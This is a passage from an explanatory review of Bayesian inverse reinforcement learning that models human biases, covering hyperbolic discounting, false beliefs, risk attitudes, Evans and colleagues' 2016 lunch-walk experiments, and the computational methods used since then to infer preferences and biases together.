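Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit neatly into the Bellman equation. Skalse and Abate note that naive and sophisticated values generally can't satisfy a local recursion, in which a state's value depends only on the next reward and the next state's value. Chan and colleagues use a recursion from an earlier model, which drops γ and divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′). For a single reward of size x at delay d, this gives x / (1 + kdx). The value falls hyperbolically with delay, but larger rewards lose a larger share of their value. A person who follows this rule also has a fixed preference between $100 and $110 a day later, which depends on k but not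 on how far away the rewards are. A library meant to detect preference reversals needs Evans and colleagues' version, which keeps track of the delay.

Reversals can also arise without hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a person as a compromise between an impulsive system whose reward function favours a doughnut and a deliberate system whose reward function favours kale. Both discount exponentially, but the impulsive system discounts more steeply. Resisting the doughnut takes effort in proportion to the discounted pleasure the impulsive system loses, so resisting tomorrow's doughnut takes less effort. The person gives in when the ratio of effort to lost pleasure is above a threshold. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, that threshold is 2 for a snack today and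 3.3 for one tomorrow. Someone with a ratio of 3 eats a doughnut today and commits to kale for tomorrow. Because this model has two reward functions, an observer who added it to the library would have to decide which one represents what the person wants.

### Planning on a false belief

A person can plan perfectly well but start from a false belief about the current state of the world or about how actions change it.

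Evans and colleagues model mistakes about the state by giving the person a probability distribution over possible states, which the person updates by Bayes' theorem as they observe more. Someone who thinks a noodle shop is probably open will walk towards it, then turn around when they see it is closed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tradition in cognitive science, Bayesian theory of mind, that models people in the same way.

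For mistakes about the effects of actions, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, replace the true transition probabilities with the person's own:

Q(s, a) = Σ P_person(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

A driver who underestimates inertia, for example, may choose the best action for the car they imagine and skid in the one they have.

This entry can have far more parameters than the others. A world with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards R(s, a), but a person's beliefs about how that world works consist of 39,600 independent probabilities. Reddy and colleagues warn that many sets of beliefs tend to explain the same behaviour equally well. An observer who sees the person do only one task may conclude that the person thinks every action leads to the best possible outcome.

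They deal with this by observing people on several tasks whose rewards are already known. They also try assuming that the person may confuse one action with another, but expects only results that some real action could produce. Their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. In a study of 12 people playing a lunar-landing game, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

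A library can use narrower families with a single parameter. To model the illusion of control, in which people overrate their influence over chance events, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale. If an action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a person with n = 2 believes it succeeds 94 per cent of the time. To model optimism, they multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale. With ω = 1, a person who tosses a fair coin for a prize worth 1 thinks they have a 73 per cent chance of winning.

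False beliefs are easy to confuse with heavy discounting. Suppose the film-watcher values being rested at 2, but thinks an early night raises their chance of feeling rested by only 40 percentage points. With γ = 0.9, the benefit of an early night is then worth 0.72 to them instead of 1.8, which is less than the film is worth. Someone with accurate beliefs and γ = 0.36 would make the same choices. Convincing evidence that an early night leaves people rested would change only the behaviour of the person with the false belief.

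### Attitudes to risk

In the models described so far, people judge an action by its average outcome, weighting each outcome by how probable they believe it is. Risk-sensitive people give some outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z, given that Z is in the worst fraction α]

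Z is the uncertain cost. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average of Z, and as α approaches 0, only the worst case counts. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, while the back road always takes 40. The main road averages 36 minutes, so a risk-neutral driver prefers it. At α = 0.5, the main road's CVaR is 42 minutes, so the driver takes the back road, as they would at any α below 0.6.

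CVaR is one of a larger class called coherent risk measures. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) used this class to infer people's attitudes to risk. The driving styles of ten people in a simulated driving game ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral, and the paper's model captured their driving better than a risk-neutral model did.

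A risk-averse person can look like someone with a false belief. The driver with α = 0.5 acts as if traffic jams happened on two days in ten instead of one. The extended version of the study, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), explains the resemblance with a theorem. Anyone who follows a coherent risk measure acts as if they considered a range of distorted probabilities and prepared for the worst of them.

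The observer can tell the two apart by reversing the stakes. If a bet pays out when there is a jam, a person who believes jams are common will overvalue it, while a risk-averse person will undervalue it. Singh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Ellsberg's urns. People would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins, and no single belief about the second urn can explain both choices.

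Entropic risk penalises bad outcomes exponentially. For a cost Z, it is

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θZ)]

A larger θ means more caution, and as θ approaches 0 the measure becomes the ordinary average. Singh and colleagues point out that the measure has a calibration problem, because slight caution about moderate stakes implies extreme caution about large ones. For example, someone who is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 would have to refuse any coin toss that could lose more than about $760, however large the prize.

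In prospect theory, people value gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Ho and Griffiths write the probability of choosing a gamble as proportional to exp(Σ π(p) u(x)), where π(p) is the weight a person gives to an outcome with probability p, and u(x) is the outcome's subjective value. Chan and colleagues model only the subjective value, as log(1 + x) for gains and −c log(1 + |x|) for losses. At c = 2, a person needs a prize above 3 to risk losing 1 on a coin toss, and a prize above 120 to risk losing 10. The predictions therefore depend on the units of reward, so the observer has to fix the reward's scale before giving c a prior.

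Curved values alone aren't evidence of a bias, because a rational person whose rewards had those values would behave the same way. Probability weighting is easier to detect. Someone who treats a 1 per cent chance as 5 per cent and values money linearly would pay up to $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, and up to $5 for insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. Someone who follows CVaR might buy the insurance but would not buy the ticket.

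*Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) also bases its agent on models of human decision-making. Singh and colleagues object that the method requires the risk measure and the form of the utility function in advance, and that both are hard to choose. A library with several forms eases this problem, but someone still has to choose which forms to include.

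### Biases that fit no entry

A planner can in principle represent any bias, but not every bias belongs naturally in one, because biases differ in kind. Limited computation changes how a person works out consequences. Weakness of will changes the balance between short-term and long-term desires within the reward. Prejudice has the same form as a preference, and people may call it a bias because they would rather not have it. If a recommendation system gradually makes someone's views more extreme, that person's preferences change, so there is no fixed reward to infer.

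To treat prejudice as part of the planner, an observer must first decide which of the person's likes and dislikes belong in the reward. It would also be circular to define a bias as a departure from the person's true preferences if those preferences are defined as whatever remains after removing their biases.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement, doesn't correspond to any part of the Bellman equation. The state would not normally include a number that has no effect on the outcome. The observer could add it to the state, but would then need a separate rule for how strongly each number affects each judgement.

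The same treatment can be framed as one that saves 90 out of 100 patients or one after which 10 die. Both descriptions give the same states, actions and probabilities, so a planner that uses only those must predict the same choice. Prospect theory can produce a framing effect if the wording changes what the person counts as a loss, but the observer then needs to know what the person counts as a loss under each description.

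Some other biases need only a modest extension. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with biases in what people attend to. An observer could approximate a person with such a bias as someone who plans in a simplified world that leaves out the things they overlook.

### Combining biases

People can have several biases at once. The student in the bar may be both impulsive and wrong about when the library closes. If each model contains only one bias, the observer has to attribute the rest of the student's behaviour to noise or to what the student wants. Evans and colleagues therefore combine several biases in a single agent.

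Biases that affect different parts of the Bellman equation are fairly easy to combine. The observer can use mistaken probabilities, distorted rewards and noisy choice in the same calculation. The result still depends on details such as whether the person evaluates gains separately or as a total. With the logarithmic value curve, two gains of 3 are worth 2.8 separately and 1.9 as a total. Two biases that affect the same part are harder to separate. For example, a short horizon and a high k both reduce the weight of later rewards.

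If a person can either have or lack each of n biases, there are 2 to the power n combinations. That is 16 for four biases, 1,024 for ten, and over a million for twenty. Varying the noise level and the strength of each bias increases the number of planners further. Suppose the observer tries ten noise levels and ten strengths, including zero, for each of four biases. Allowing every combination gives 100,000 planners, compared with 370 if a person can have at most one bias besides noise. The observer has to run each planner on every candidate reward. With 64 rewards, the number in Chan and colleagues' smallest test worlds, that means 6.4 million planning problems instead of about 24,000.

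A compromise is to allow at most two biases at once, which reduces the 1,024 combinations of ten biases to 56. This still includes the student who is both impulsive and mistaken, and it avoids spreading the prior over many larger combinations that could each explain almost any behaviour.

Ho and Griffiths describe another approach, resource rationality, which treats many heuristics and biases as the best a person can do with limited time and computing power. A single model of those limits might replace several entries in the library, but it would not replace all of them. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may have had plenty of time to think but not known that it was closed.

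## The first joint inference of preferences, beliefs and time inconsistency

By 2014, researchers had programs that could infer what a person wants while allowing for the person's false beliefs. In a paper for the AAAI conference in February 2016, Evans and colleagues added time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. They inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from a few short walks across a map. In slides for a talk on the paper, they said they aimed to show that an observer who ignores biases gets people's preferences wrong even in simple, everyday situations.

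### The agent as a program

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five quantities:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, β)

p(s) is the person's belief about the state of the world, such as whether a shop is open. U is the utility function, their name for the reward. Y is the person's type, which can be no discounting, naive hyperbolic discounting or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. The discount strength k and the noise parameter β work as before, although the paper writes β as α. In the notation of the joint posterior, U is the reward R, Y is the bias model m, and the other three are the parameters φ. The library therefore has three members, and a person of any type can also hold false beliefs.

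They wrote this model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and comes with a general routine for inferring which choices probably led to an outcome. Their language, WebPPL, lets them model a person with two short functions that call each other. One picks an action, favouring those with higher expected utility. The other calculates expected utility by simulating the next state and calling the first function to predict what the person would do there.

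Because of this loop, the program contains the person's forecast of their own behaviour, including any errors in the forecast. Both naive and sophisticated people expect to make some random mistakes later.

Evans and colleagues computed the posterior by replacing each continuous quantity with a grid of values and evaluating every combination. They reduced the computation with dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results for reuse. The answer is exact for the chosen grid, but each extra quantity multiplies the number of combinations, so the method suits only small problems.

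### Two walks to lunch

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, one slightly nearer to the starting point. Like the naive diner described earlier, Alice turns off the route to the café and eats at the farther doughnut branch. Beth, like the sophisticated diner, takes the longer route to the café.

Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she prefers. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was nearer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. The posterior therefore favours two explanations: either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is a naive discounter who prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

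An example with invented numbers shows how tight this second condition is. Suppose the nearer doughnut branch is 4 steps from the start and the café is 8. Halfway to the café, Alice passes a turning that leads to the other branch in 1 step. A doughnut is worth 10, k is 1, and there is no noise. At the start, the nearer doughnut's discounted value is 10/5 = 2, so she sets out for the café only if it is worth more than 18, since 18/9 = 2. At the turning, the doughnut's discounted value is 10/2 = 5, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 25, since 25/5 = 5.

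Beth is sophisticated, so she knows what would happen at the turning. If her longer route takes 10 steps, she chooses it over the nearer doughnut only if the café is worth more than 22. If it were worth more than 25, she could safely take the short route. The range for each walk changes with k:

| Discount strength k | Café's worth, from Alice's walk | Café's worth, from Beth's walk |
|---|---|---|
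| 0.1 | no value fits | no value fits |
| 0.3 | 15.5 to 16.9 | no value fits |
| 1 | 18 to 25 | 22 to 25 |
| 4 | 19.4 to 34 | 24.1 to 34 |

The posterior in the paper has a similar shape. For Beth's walk, it is highest where the café's utility and the discount strength k balance. If the café's utility is low, no value of k explains the walk well, because she would have gone straight to the doughnuts. An observer who learned k from another source would therefore also learn something about how much Beth likes the café.

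If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, a third possible explanation is that she was heading for noodles, found the door locked, and settled for the café. If she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most probable when she also likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she would not have gone that way. If she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles has no effect on her walk, so the observer learns nothing about that taste from the walk.

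On this reading, the café was Beth's second choice, and she may have no problem with temptation. Her walk by itself is compatible with self-control, a mistaken belief or noise, and the posterior gives some probability to all three.

### Three lunches

In another example, Evans and colleagues show the same person choosing lunch on three maps. The person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. The posterior probability that the person prefers the café is 0.59 ± 0.05.

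A sophisticated person who prefers the café can still end up with doughnuts when no route avoids the temptation. Someone who prefers doughnuts is unlikely to take the long walk to the café unless their choices are very noisy, so the figure of 0.59 rises as Evans and colleagues lower the prior probability of high noise.

A probability of 0.59 means odds of about 1.4 to 1 that the person prefers the café. If the case for doughnuts depended entirely on high noise, halving the prior probability of high noise would roughly double those odds and raise the probability to about 0.74. The conclusion that the person prefers the café, which they chose less often, is therefore fairly weak and depends partly on how erratic the observer initially thought people were.

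If the library has no model of time inconsistency, the observer infers that the person probably prefers doughnuts and must attribute the café visit to noise. With so much inferred noise, the observer can predict little about where the person will eat next. An observer who allows for temptation can predict that the person will choose the café when a route avoids the doughnuts and give in when every route passes them.

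### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented characters, so Evans and colleagues could not test the inferences against their real preferences. Instead, the team asked people to interpret the same walks. They surveyed hundreds of people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, according to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a summary of the project for its funder. The team treated human judgement as a gold standard, at least for simple, everyday situations.

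In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. The others included wanting variety and, for Beth, liking long walks.

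The setting favoured the temptation explanation because the instructions ruled out false beliefs, the earlier walks had already suggested a preference for the café, and temptation was on the list of answers. But the list came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own explanations, so some of them did think of temptation unprompted.

In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and did not know whether the person had accurate information. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's, on a map where the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. To compare these with the model, they defined each type of explanation formally. For example, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" became a belief of more than 0.85 that it is open, and a preference for one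 doughnut branch became a higher utility for that branch.

They then calculated the probability of each walk under each explanation and rescaled the results to add up to one, which treats the explanations as equally likely beforehand. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and in both cases false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation. Agreement on the top three is a fairly easy test to pass, because there were only four categories and one was a catch-all.

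Temptation did badly in the model because, as the table above shows, Alice's walk is improbable even if the observer knows that she is naive. Only a narrow range of utilities would produce it. If she falsely believes that the nearer doughnut branch is closed, many more combinations of utilities would produce the same walk. Because of this Occam factor, temptation can have a lower probability than other explanations after one walk, even when it is the right one.

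The third experiment used the three lunches. Of 50 participants, 54 per cent inferred that the person preferred the café, compared with the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but 7 points is the standard error. The usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points for 27 people out of 50. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split, which guessing would also produce.

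The result still counts against the idea that people assume others prefer what they choose most often. If everyone had reasoned that way, nearly all 50 participants would have answered doughnuts. The result is weaker evidence that people reason as the model does, because 54 per cent is the share of people who gave a particular answer, while 0.59 is a degree of belief. If every participant had been 59 per cent sure of the café and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the café.

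### Why agreement does not establish the preference

Evans and colleagues justify their standard by assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. This assumption has some merit, because people spend their lives guessing what friends and relatives want and often find out when they guess wrong. If a method reached bizarre conclusions about an everyday choice like lunch, it would be hard to trust it with more important ones.

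But the judges share the model's main assumptions, which are that a person has a stable underlying preference and that temptation interferes with it. If a diner had decided that the pleasure of a doughnut was worth more than a healthy lunch, and took the long route that day for the view, the judges' explanation could match the model's and both could be wrong. Agreement shows that the model captures part of how people explain one another, but it is little evidence that those explanations are true.

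A more direct test would need an independent measure of the preference. The grant proposal that Kumar reproduces included a plan to apply the algorithms to real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgements about what they prefer. The 2016 paper uses invented diners and outside judges, and Evans and colleagues list more realistic problems and alternatives to human judges as priorities for later work. People's own reports would be a better check here, though someone who has just given in to temptation may explain it away.

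### Procrastination and short-sighted planning

In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans develops models of false belief and time inconsistency, also written as probabilistic programs. He distinguishes a person's actual preferences from informed ones. For example, if Beth walks towards a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, her actual preference is to go there, but her informed preference is not to.

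In autumn 2015, a companion workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, added short-sighted planning to the library. Kumar lists the paper's additions as planners who simulate only a sample of possible futures, two kinds of myopic planner, and a situation in which time-inconsistent people procrastinate. The paper shows that an observer who assumes optimal planning makes mistakes in these situations, which can become arbitrarily large.

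*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook that Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives a detailed example of procrastination. A person has ten days to do a task. Working has a utility of −1 and brings a reward the next day. The reward starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 with each day of waiting. Someone who doesn't discount does the work immediately. A naive discounter with k = 2 values working today at −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so they wait. They keep waiting until the last day, when they do the work because it is worth 0.07 and giving up is worth nothing.

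The example compares two observers who watch this person put the task off. One assumes that the person doesn't discount, and the other also allows for naive discounting. With two days left, the first observer is almost certain that the person doesn't care about the reward, and gives only a 0.005 probability that they will do the work at the last minute. The second gives about 0.2. It is no higher because the person might not discount at all, or might discount so heavily that they never do the work.

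When the person does the work on the last day, that single observation favours the second observer's assumptions by about 40 to 1. The first observer must now conclude that the person is extremely erratic and values the reward far more than they dislike the work. The second observer raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of the noise.

The textbook also covers two kinds of myopia. A reward-myopic person has the short planning horizon described earlier. An update-myopic person takes all future rewards into account but assumes that they will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. In an unfamiliar city, a good way to find dinner is to walk to a busy street and look for the fullest restaurant. If reaching the street takes more than that number of steps, the update-myopic person sees no point in going, because they don't expect to learn anything there.

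Reward-myopia makes people explore too little, which can mislead an observer about what they like. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it gives champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to them, and they choose chocolate.

If a person who plans optimally has two choices to make and chooses chocolate first, chocolate must be worth at least 9.2 to them. With ten choices it must be worth at least 16.2, because discovering champagne early would improve many later choices. A person who considers only the next choice will stay with chocolate if it is worth more than 0.3 × 20 = 6. An observer who assumes optimal planning could therefore conclude that someone who values chocolate at 7 values it at more than 16, and the error would be ten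 times larger if all the values were. An observer who allows for myopia can explain the lack of exploration without inferring such a high value for chocolate.

This observer already knows that the person gives champagne a 30 per cent chance. An observer who didn't know this could explain the same choice differently, because a far-sighted person who thought champagne very unlikely would also stay with chocolate.

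## Computing the posterior, and the systems built since 2016

Alice and Beth's map was small enough for Evans and colleagues to check every combination of values on a grid. On larger problems, Bayes' theorem is still easy to apply, but the likelihood takes a lot of computation because the observer has to run a planner for every candidate reward, under every bias model and every parameter value.

### The cost of a modest grid

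Suppose a person can eat at three restaurants, and the observer considers ten possible utilities for each. That makes 1,000 candidate rewards. The observer also allows ten noise levels β and uses this library:

| Bias model | Settings besides β | Planner runs per reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | none | 1 |
| short horizon | 5 horizons | 5 |
| false belief about opening hours | 10 beliefs | 10 |
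| risk-sensitive | 10 values of α | 10 |
| naive hyperbolic | 10 values of k | 100 |
| sophisticated hyperbolic | 10 values of k | 100 |

The total is 226 runs per reward, or 226,000 altogether. The non-hyperbolic models need less computation because their action values here assume no future mistakes, so the observer can compute Q once and apply the Boltzmann formula ten times. In Evans and colleagues' hyperbolic models, people allow for their own later mistakes, so changing β changes the plan.

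At a hundredth of a second per run, the whole grid takes 38 minutes. Adding a fourth restaurant makes it take ten times as long. A longer record of behavior on the same map adds almost no computing time, because the planner has already computed the probability of every action in every state. Each new map requires running the planner again.

A hundredth of a second is realistic only for small maps. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, timed standard Bayesian IRL on a maze of doors, keys and gems with about 100,000 states. Planning for three goals took 55 minutes, and the values had not converged. At that speed, about 18 minutes per goal, 226,000 runs would take about eight years.

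### Enumeration and random walks

The simplest method is enumeration with dynamic programming, which Evans and colleagues used. It also gives each model's marginal likelihood without extra computation, as a sum over that model's part of the enumerated grid. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which Ramachandran and Amir used for the first Bayesian IRL, replaces the grid with a random walk. The observer starts from some reward and parameter values, proposes a small change, and runs the planner for the new values. The walk always moves to the new point if its posterior probability is higher, but if the new point is a third as probable, the walk moves there with probability one third. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to its posterior probability, so it uses few planner runs on rewards that fit badly.

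To cover a library, the walk also has to jump between bias models, which may have different numbers of parameters. A jump from the Boltzmann model to the hyperbolic one draws a value of k, for example from its prior, and a jump back discards it. This is called reversible-jump MCMC. The share of steps the walk spends in each model estimates that model's weight.

Such a walk can easily get stuck. For the student after three evenings that ended in the bar, with a prior probability of 1 per cent on the naive hyperbolic model, the best explanation is a naive discounter who prefers studying. The second best is a Boltzmann-rational student who prefers the bar. If the walk changes only one thing at a time, it must pass through a poor explanation to get from one to the other. Starting from the second-best explanation, it accepts a change of bias model once in 99 tries and a change of preference once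 in 16. Starting from the best, it accepts these changes once in 81 tries and once in 512. If a proposal changes both together, the walk always accepts the move from second best to best, and accepts the reverse move 19 per cent of the time. With thousands of possible rewards, though, the designer seldom knows which ones to pair with a change of bias model.

Each step of the walk still needs a planner run. Bajgar and colleagues describe a way round this, which an earlier method called ValueWalk also uses: explore possible action values instead of possible rewards. Getting from a reward to its action values takes many rounds of the Bellman equation, but getting back takes one:

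R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

In the film example, the rested person's early night has a Q of 20 and leads to a state worth 20, so its reward is 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. The film has a Q of 19.2 and leads to a state worth 18, so its reward is 3.

This shortcut works for only some of the bias models in a library. It works for someone with false beliefs about what actions do, because the observer can compute the expectation using those beliefs. It fails for someone who plans only h steps ahead, because today they value tomorrow's state by looking h − 1 steps beyond it, but tomorrow they will look the full h steps. It also fails for a hyperbolic discounter, who values tomorrow's state differently today than they will tomorrow. In both cases, today's action values don't contain enough information to recover the reward in one step.

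### Following a plan as it unfolds

Standard Bayesian IRL computes a complete policy for every goal before it looks at any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people don't plan everything in advance either. Their simulated person searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, follows the unfinished plan, and searches again when it ends or something unexpected happens. The budget, the number of states the person examines, is random. The search is noisy too, and favours a state s with probability proportional to

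exp(−(cost so far + estimated distance to the goal) / noise)

The observer uses sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, called particles, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the person moves, the observer does the following:

1. It extends any plan that has run out, and leaves the others alone.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation under that plan.
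3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.
4. After such a reshuffle, it tries replacing some particles with other goals near the person's position, or with plans that branch off where the old plan went wrong.

The last step lets the observer recover a goal that it dropped too early, although the main experiments omitted this step and used ten particles per goal. In the maze, start-up took 3.3 seconds instead of 55 minutes. Three quarters of the way through each walk, the new method ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time, while the standard method still did no better than guessing among the three gems. With 20 goals and about 10³⁰ states, the new method was right 87 per cent of the time at the same stage.

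On the smallest problem, a taxi grid with 125 states, the standard method was faster and, by the three-quarter mark, more accurate (92 per cent against 67 per cent). Exact planning is the better choice when it is computationally feasible for the observer.

The particle method can also infer goals from failed plans. In one example, a character uses its only key on a door near the blue gem, not realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. The method still infers that the character wanted the blue gem. In another, a character turns back for a key it had missed. The standard method assumes Boltzmann noise, which makes undoing a move fairly likely whatever the goal, so it kept favouring the wrong gem.

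The experiments used a finite list of goals and fixed the planner's general settings in advance. The observer inferred what the person wanted and how far they had planned, but not which of several kinds of bias they had. Most of the behaviour was simulated, but a test on five people, with 30 walks each, gave accuracies of 79 per cent in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-building task.

### Approximating the posterior with a neural network

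Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a convenient family of probability distributions and adjusts its parameters to find the member closest to the posterior.

In the system that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2026, the distribution covers the action values. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a standard deviation for Q, along with information about how this Q varies with the others. Those connections matter because raising every Q in a state by the same amount leaves the choices unchanged. The network trains to minimise

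−(log-probability of the observed choices) + (distance of the implied reward distribution from the prior)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The system uses the one-step formula to get from action values to rewards. The highest of several uncertain action values does not have a Gaussian distribution, so the system approximates its distribution by comparing two actions at a time.

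Bajgar and colleagues compared the result with a long MCMC run on 100 small random grids. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, the MCMC intervals 89 per cent, and those of an earlier variational method, AVRIL, only 52 per cent. AVRIL is overconfident about the reward because it keeps a single best estimate of the action values. In a joint posterior, such overconfidence could hide a second explanation that fits the behaviour almost as well.

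The method also scales. From 20 recorded games of Pong, using only the screen image, it learned to score 19.7 on average, compared with 20.0 for the best competing method, which does not measure uncertainty. But the experts were simulated, and the only choice model was Boltzmann. Extending the system to a hyperbolic discounter would take more than changing settings, because the one-step formula would no longer apply.

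### Why model weights are harder to compute

A method can estimate the reward well within each bias model and still give poor model weights, because the weights depend on the marginal likelihood P(D | m), which inference within one model doesn't require. MCMC only compares the probabilities of two points, so P(D | m) cancels out. Variational training can also leave it out, because it is a constant that doesn't affect which settings are best.

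The obvious way to estimate a model's marginal likelihood is to draw rewards and parameters from the prior and average their likelihoods. This needs a great many draws if few combinations fit the record. Suppose one combination in 10,000 explains the record well and the others barely explain it. An observer who tries 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing every good one, and will then conclude that the model explains the record badly. If one of the 1,000 is good, the estimate is about ten times too high.

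Samples from the posterior seem a better source, since they concentrate on the combinations that fit. There is even an exact formula:

1 / P(D | m) = average of 1 / likelihood over the posterior

The average depends heavily on points that the sampler almost never visits. For example, after the student's three evenings, the naive hyperbolic model's two preferences have likelihoods of 0.064 for studying and 0.000125 for the bar, so the marginal likelihood is 0.032. Half of the average in the formula comes from the bar, which appears in only one posterior sample in 513. An observer who draws 100 samples will probably see only "study" and report 0.064, twice the right answer. With 1,000 equally likely rewards and only one that fits, the same mistake would make the estimate 1,000 times too high and wipe out the penalty for flexibility.

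A more reliable method moves from the prior to the posterior in small steps, raising the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1 and estimating the change at each step. The observer has to sample properly at every step, which requires many more planner runs.

Particle filters have an advantage here because they compute a probability for each action before updating on it, and the product of these probabilities estimates the marginal likelihood. For the student, the probabilities are 0.225, 0.36 and 0.39, so the estimate is 0.032. The estimate can be poor if too few particles survive.

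Variational methods often give a lower bound on log P(D | m), and the gap between the bound and the true value can differ between models. If the gap is 1 for the Boltzmann model and 4 for the hyperbolic one, a Bayes factor computed from the bounds is off by a factor of about 20. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a cruder shortcut that takes the log of the best-fit likelihood and subtracts half the number of parameters times the log of the number of observations. It needs no integral, but it ignores how wide the priors are.

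### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

Several systems since 2016 have kept the idea of estimating wants and errors at the same time, usually for one kind of error. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a person's reward together with the person's beliefs about what actions do. Their prior on those beliefs is

P(beliefs) ∝ exp(λ × log-probability that the beliefs give to the observed transitions)

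A large λ means the observer expects the person to understand the world well. The system repeatedly improves the policy, then the reward, then the beliefs, and so searches for the single most probable combination instead of computing the whole posterior.

A test on a 5 × 5 grid shows the effect of the prior. A simulated expert walked from one corner to the only goal, in the opposite corner. With λ = 0.001, the system explained the walk partly by attributing to the expert an optimistic, false belief that it could move diagonally towards the goal. It also assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the inferred beliefs included fewer impossible moves, and the high rewards were close to the goal.

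On standard simulated robot tasks, the two versions of the method beat the rival methods in six of nine settings. The main aim was a policy that performs well in places the data doesn't cover. The experiments used no human behaviour, so they don't show that the method can recover a false belief that someone actually holds. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased people to future work.

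Short-sightedness is harder to infer in games, because each agent's best move depends on what the others will do. By 2024, researchers had estimated how much agents in such games cared about later outcomes compared with immediate ones, using simulated delivery robots and recordings of people walking, cycling and driving. They modeled one family of bias, ranging from short-sighted to far-sighted, and did not include competing explanations such as a false belief about the other agents.

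### Attention and memory when the reward is known

An observer that already knows the reward only has to infer the bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* does this for drivers who overlook things. The simulated driver picks a set of objects to think about and plans as if nothing else were on the road. It tends to pick small sets that lead to good driving, but it also has habits, such as ignoring ice. The observer estimates the strength of each habit by summing the probability of the observed driving over all the sets the driver might have considered.

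In a small grid world, dynamic programming gave exact answers. The team simulated 1,000 drivers, each with 125 drives, and recovered their habits concerning ice and traffic cones well. They had more trouble with parked cars, because hitting one ends the drive with a large penalty, so even a driver with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually takes them into account.

The team then applied the method to ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. A scene with 15 vehicles has 32,768 possible sets of vehicles to consider, so the team allowed the driver to consider only one vehicle at a time. They also replaced repeated planning with a pretrained driving network and hid the other vehicles from it. Twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough to estimate three attention habits in 215 simulated drivers. The surrounding traffic followed recorded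 human routes.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) models people who plan sensibly from a poor memory. A simulated person in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the arm with the matching object. At every step, each stored sighting fades with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, one sighting has only a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, and the simulated person learned to look several times. At 0.7 they went back to check, and at 1 they guessed without looking.

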